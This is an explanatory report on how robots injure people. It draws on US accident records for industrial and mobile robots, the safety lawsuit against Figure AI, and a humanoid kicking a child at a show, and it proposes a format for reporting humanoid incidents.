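Manufacturers do not have to publish how long their humanoids take to stop or how often they fall, so most outside evidence on how robots injure people comes from accident records. Nearly all of these records involve conventional robots, such as welding arms and driverless forklifts. The evidence on humanoids consists of a lawsuit, some videos and a handful of news reports.

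### Deaths and injuries around conventional robots

The first robot-related death in the United States occurred in 1979, when a robot arm that retrieved parts at a Ford plant struck and killed a worker named Robert Williams (Layne, 2023, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*). The robot kept working, and nobody found him for 30 minutes. An emergency stop could have saved him only if somebody had seen the danger, and apparently nothing on the robot detected a person in its path or stopped it after the collision.

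Layne worked at NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety. He searched a national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 such deaths in 26 years, 32 of them in manufacturing. The number of victims hit by a robot moving under its own power was also 32, according to the descriptions.

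Someone was doing maintenance on the robot in at least 24 of the 41 cases, or 58.5%. The type of work is known in 17 of these, and in 12 of those 17 it was freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The true share of maintenance cases is probably higher, because the older descriptions are short. Maintenance appears in the descriptions of 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones.

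Patrick Davison, then in charge of standards at the US robot industry's association, says in *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* that serious injuries during production are very unlikely. Layne's figures only partly support him, because normal production probably accounts for several of the other 17 deaths, even if some of them also happened during maintenance.

Non-fatal injuries are harder to count. US employers must report to OSHA any work injury that leads to an amputation, the loss of an eye or admission to hospital. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which led to 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which led to 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

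Sanders and colleagues conclude that guards and collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual limbs. This is a useful warning for anyone testing a humanoid's person detector, which may recognise a whole person but miss a hand that reaches around a shelf. Even good detection at the edge of a cell does not help a technician who has to work inside the machine. In 2018, a robot's drive belt and pulley caught an employee's finger during troubleshooting and amputated it, according to The Machine Record's *Employee's Finger Is Amputated During Maintenance On Robot*. (The Machine Record is an online register of accidents with automated machines, and this entry comes from an OSHA record.)

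The largest US collection also includes less serious injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work.

| Record | Period | Cases | Involving mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, US (Layne) | 1992–2017 | 41 | 7 (17%) |
| Severe injuries reported to OSHA (Sanders and colleagues) | 2015–2022 | 77 | 23 (30%) |
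| Compensation claims, Ohio (Suresh and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 64 (6%) |

A better stop would not have prevented many of the Ohio injuries. Overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting a robot part, accounted for 222 claims, and falls, slips and trips accounted for another 114. At least 202 claims involved a robot without power.

Suresh and colleagues also classify three-quarters of the claims as "collaborative", a category that covers applications such as assembly and welding in a shared workspace. The claims go back to 2001, before companies widely used arms designed to work beside people. The figure therefore doesn't show that such arms cause most robot injuries.

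Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues plausibly suggest that better safety standards may have contributed, but Ohio also lost many factory jobs in that time. They could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for some employers.

Layne found no such fall in deaths. There were 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies worldwide installed about eight times as many industrial robots in 2017 as in 1993. If US factories added robots at a roughly similar pace, deaths per robot went down.

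### How the safeguards failed

Layne does not count how many safeguards were missing, defeated or working as designed. Individual cases show more.

Some victims walked up to a robot that was plainly running. In 1984, a worker entered the cell of an automated die-casting system without shutting it down or locking it out, and the robot's arm struck the worker. Locking out means switching off a machine's energy and securing the switch, usually with a personal padlock, so nobody can turn it back on. The 1984 accident is probably the one that Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, call the first publicly documented robot-related death in the U.S., although Williams had died five years earlier.

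An interlock on the cell door is supposed to protect a worker who forgets to lock out the robot. In 2017, a worker entered a cell to adjust guide rails, and the robot started a cycle and pinned the worker against a conveyor. The summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot* does not mention an interlock. The cell may have lacked one, or somebody may have bypassed it, which German surveys found to be common.

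Other victims may have thought that the robot had stopped. Layne describes a laser-guided forklift that restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. Another worker was on top of a robot, looking for tools, when the moulding machine began its next cycle. A third accidentally triggered a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck the worker. None of these machines had been locked out. A robot waiting for a signal looks the same as one without power, and clearing an obstruction may send that signal.

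A humanoid that keeps its balance after a stop is, like that forklift, motionless but still powered. Because so many deaths happen during maintenance, manufacturers should treat lowering the robot to the ground as part of every repair.

An interlock can also work as designed and still fail to protect a worker. In 2019, an employee troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door from the inside. The robot arm then ruptured the employee's intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. The switch detected only whether the door was closed, not whether anyone was in the cell. Closing the door would have been harmless if the employee had needed to take a key out of the door lock and the robot could not run without that key.

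The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a fatal accident in 2018. A 63-year-old employee adjusted a sensor in a cell with three robots, then told the operator to restart them to confirm that the fault was gone. The employee watched two full cycles without trouble and stepped into one robot's area during the third. The robot came down on the employee's head and pushed it onto a metal probe.

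Two people had agreed to that restart, but they assumed that the employee would stay out of reach, and nothing cancelled their approval when the employee moved. The robots could not be locked out because they had to run for the test. The usual protection for such work is an enabling switch held by the employee and a low speed limit, but it is unclear from the summary whether the cell had either.

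A stop can also be placed where reaching for it is dangerous. In one Ohio claim, a worker reached underneath an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over the worker's hand.

Washington State investigated two accidents, one of them fatal, and published safety recommendations for laser-guided forklifts and demolition robots (Claims Journal, 2019). CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* lists measures such as a spotter for the operator and a warning system based on radio tags. The tags can reveal people a camera cannot see, but they do not protect a visitor who isn't wearing one.

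### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The most detailed allegations about humanoids come from Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, an American company that wants to put humanoids into factories and homes. He sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims it fired him for raising safety concerns.

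In *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Landymore reports Gruendel's allegation that the Figure 02 robot hit with 20 times the force that causes pain in impact tests. Gruendel estimated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. In a separate malfunction, a robot allegedly punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 mm deep in its steel door and narrowly missing an employee.

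The complaint also covers the emergency stop. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post, lists allegations that Figure dropped a certification for its emergency stop and that employees stood close to robots without barriers, training or reliable stop controls. A robot also allegedly came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that the company allegedly had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses, and that Gruendel had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop.

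Figure denies all this. A spokesperson said the company fired Gruendel for poor performance and would "thoroughly discredit" his allegations in court. According to the complaint, the company told him at the time that the reason was a change in business direction, and it had given him a raise and a good review only weeks earlier. Kalil also quotes a June 2025 post in which Gruendel praised the company's "safety-forward approach", though the post was mainly about the battery and Gruendel still worked there when he wrote it.

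None of these three accounts mentions anyone pressing a stop when the robot punched the refrigerator. A stop would hardly have helped, because a fist moving at 3 metres per second covers 60 cm in a fifth of a second, before a person could react. Protection against a sudden punch has to come from limits on speed and force, or from keeping people out of reach. The alleged forces are hard to compare with the limits in ISO/TS 15066 without knowing which part of the body is involved, how fast the arm was moving and what device measured the force.

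The case may never settle whether the robots were dangerous. One of the California laws that Gruendel relies on protects employees who report what they "reasonably believe" is a violation, as DDG explains. He could therefore win even if he was mistaken about the robots, or lose despite being right if Figure had another reason to fire him. The proceedings could still make the test results and robot logs public.

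### A kick at a public show

In June 2026, news sites published a video of a humanoid kicking a small child in the stomach during a martial-arts demonstration at a public show in China. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, describes the kick as accidental and says the incident ended well. Herda (2026), in *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy*, links the incident to the G1, the Unitree model that Siemens used in its cell, and asks who is to blame.

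Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". That may well be true, but it does not excuse the demonstration. If nothing broke, the robot performed a planned kick while the child was within reach. Either no safety function checked whether the space was clear, or it did not prevent the kick. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is meant to find hazards like this, which can arise without any component failing.

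The video shows the kick, but not what software the robot was running or whether an operator had started the movement. It is also unclear whether anyone had an emergency stop within reach or tried to use it. Once the leg was swinging, it would have been too late to press the button. Staff could have stopped the show when the child came close, but stopping a robot while it is balancing on one leg can make it fall on the child. A barrier a few metres from the robot would have been simpler and more reliable.

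No safety authority appears to have published a finding that a humanoid has injured anyone. This is weak evidence that humanoids are safe, because authorities have few ways of learning about such injuries. For example, even if the kick to a child at a show had happened in the US, no employer would have had to report it to OSHA as a work injury, because the child was not an employee.

### What the records leave out

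Even deaths are hard to count. Layne found 41 deaths for 1992 to 2017, but NIOSH had earlier reported 61 for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. Layne's stricter check of each case may explain much of the difference. Yet he believes his figure is too low, because his search could find only deaths whose descriptions contained his search terms.

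The US classification of injuries had no separate code for robots, so a surgical robot, for example, shared a code with other medical equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering robot codes when Layne wrote, but a single code for all robots would still put a humanoid with a learned controller in the same group as a welding arm from 1995.

Accident totals are also hard to compare between countries. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, almost five times as many as Sanders and colleagues found in the US over eight years. But the US reports cover only severe injuries, and South Korean factories use a large number of robots, so the two totals are weak evidence of which country is safer.

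A rate also needs a count of the hours that people spend near robots, and nobody collects it. OSHA cites an estimate of more than 2 million robots in workplaces worldwide at the end of 2018, but many of these worked behind fences. For humanoids, the missing figure can change the conclusion completely. Suppose that 7,000 humanoids run for 1,000 hours each in a year and injure nobody. With 95% confidence, the injury rate is then below about

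3 / (hours near people).

If people were nearby 10% of the time, or 700,000 hours, the limit is about 4 injuries per million hours. If they were nearby only 1% of the time, it is 43 per million hours. Both figures assume that every injury would have become known. If only half would have, both limits double.

Accident descriptions often omit the facts that matter most for judging an emergency stop. In 55% of the Ohio claims, Suresh and colleagues could not determine whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they could not determine whether it had power. Readers cannot tell from an injured worker's few sentences how long the robot took to stop or which software it was running. The robot's logs might contain this information, but they usually belong to the manufacturer or the employer.

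Public records contain even fewer near misses than injuries, although near misses should be far more common. Online videos fill part of the gap, but people film public shows much more often than night shifts in warehouses. News databases can also include unproven claims. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025) is an entry in an AI incident monitor, with a summary written by AI. It records allegations, so counting it as an accident would treat an untested claim as fact.

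### How automated vehicles compare

US regulators know much more about crashes of automated vehicles than about robot accidents. Since 2021, the road safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use at any time during the 30 seconds before impact. The reports include the vehicle's speed before the crash and the version of the driving system. NHTSA publishes the data, though companies can ask it to withhold some entries as confidential, including the system version.

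The 30-second rule would be useful for robots too. A humanoid's learned controller may hand control to the fallback controller just before a fall, much as a car's software may hand control to the driver just before a crash. If a report listed only the program in control at impact, readers would blame the fallback controller for a position that the learned controller had put the robot in.

NHTSA warns that the vehicle data are not adjusted for distance driven, and that more than one company may report the same crash. A company with good sensors and constant radio contact will also learn of more minor crashes than one without them. Regulators who copied the scheme for robots should therefore require companies to report how many hours their robots operate near people, as well as any incidents.

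The US has no comparable scheme for robots in general. In the EU, the Commission has not yet added the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents to machinery law.

### What a robot incident report should contain

Suresh and colleagues suggest including the robot's model number in injury reports. A report on a humanoid would need much more information. The table shows a possible report for an invented accident in which a humanoid required to stop within 1.3 seconds bumps into a worker.

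| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software versions | Walking policy 4.2, fallback controller 1.7, person detector 3.0 | Which other robots could do the same |
| Task and mode | Carrying a box in automatic mode | Whether it was normal work or maintenance |
| Person | One worker, kneeling, 0.9 m away when the stop began | Whether the detector should have reacted sooner |
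| Stop demand | Laser scanner, 14:03:07.20 | Whether a person or a safeguard triggered the stop |
| Command received | 14:03:07.32 | How much time the communication took |
| Standstill | 14:03:08.90, after 0.7 m | Whether the robot met its requirement |
| End state | Standing, box still in its hands | Whether the stop created a new danger |
| Approval | Supervisor allowed entry to aisle 6 at 14:01:50, using the robot's camera | Whether the approver had an independent and recent view |
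| Safeguards out of use | None | Whether anyone had muted or defeated one |
| Harm | Bruised shoulder | How serious the accident was |
| Exposure | 212 hours near people since the last update | How often such accidents happen |

In this example, the robot took 1.7 seconds to stop, which was 0.4 seconds too long. Communication accounted for only 0.12 seconds, so a faster radio link would not solve the problem, and investigators should look at the fallback controller, the load and the floor. The approval was 77 seconds old and relied on the robot's own camera, which may have missed the kneeling worker just as the person detector did.

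The safety controller and the robot need a common time signal, because the logged times are useful only if their clocks match. The log should cover at least the 30 seconds before the stop and be stored on hardware that survives a fall, where the learned controller cannot overwrite it.

Companies will object that such reports expose trade secrets and invite lawsuits. For near misses, the US aviation reporting system partly addresses this objection. Pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes names before sharing what it has learned, and the regulator that could punish them does not run the system. A similar system for robots could take reports from technicians as well as manufacturers, so near misses could become public without a lawsuit. Confidentiality is harder to justify for injuries, because people who work beside the same robot model have a strong claim to know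 about them.
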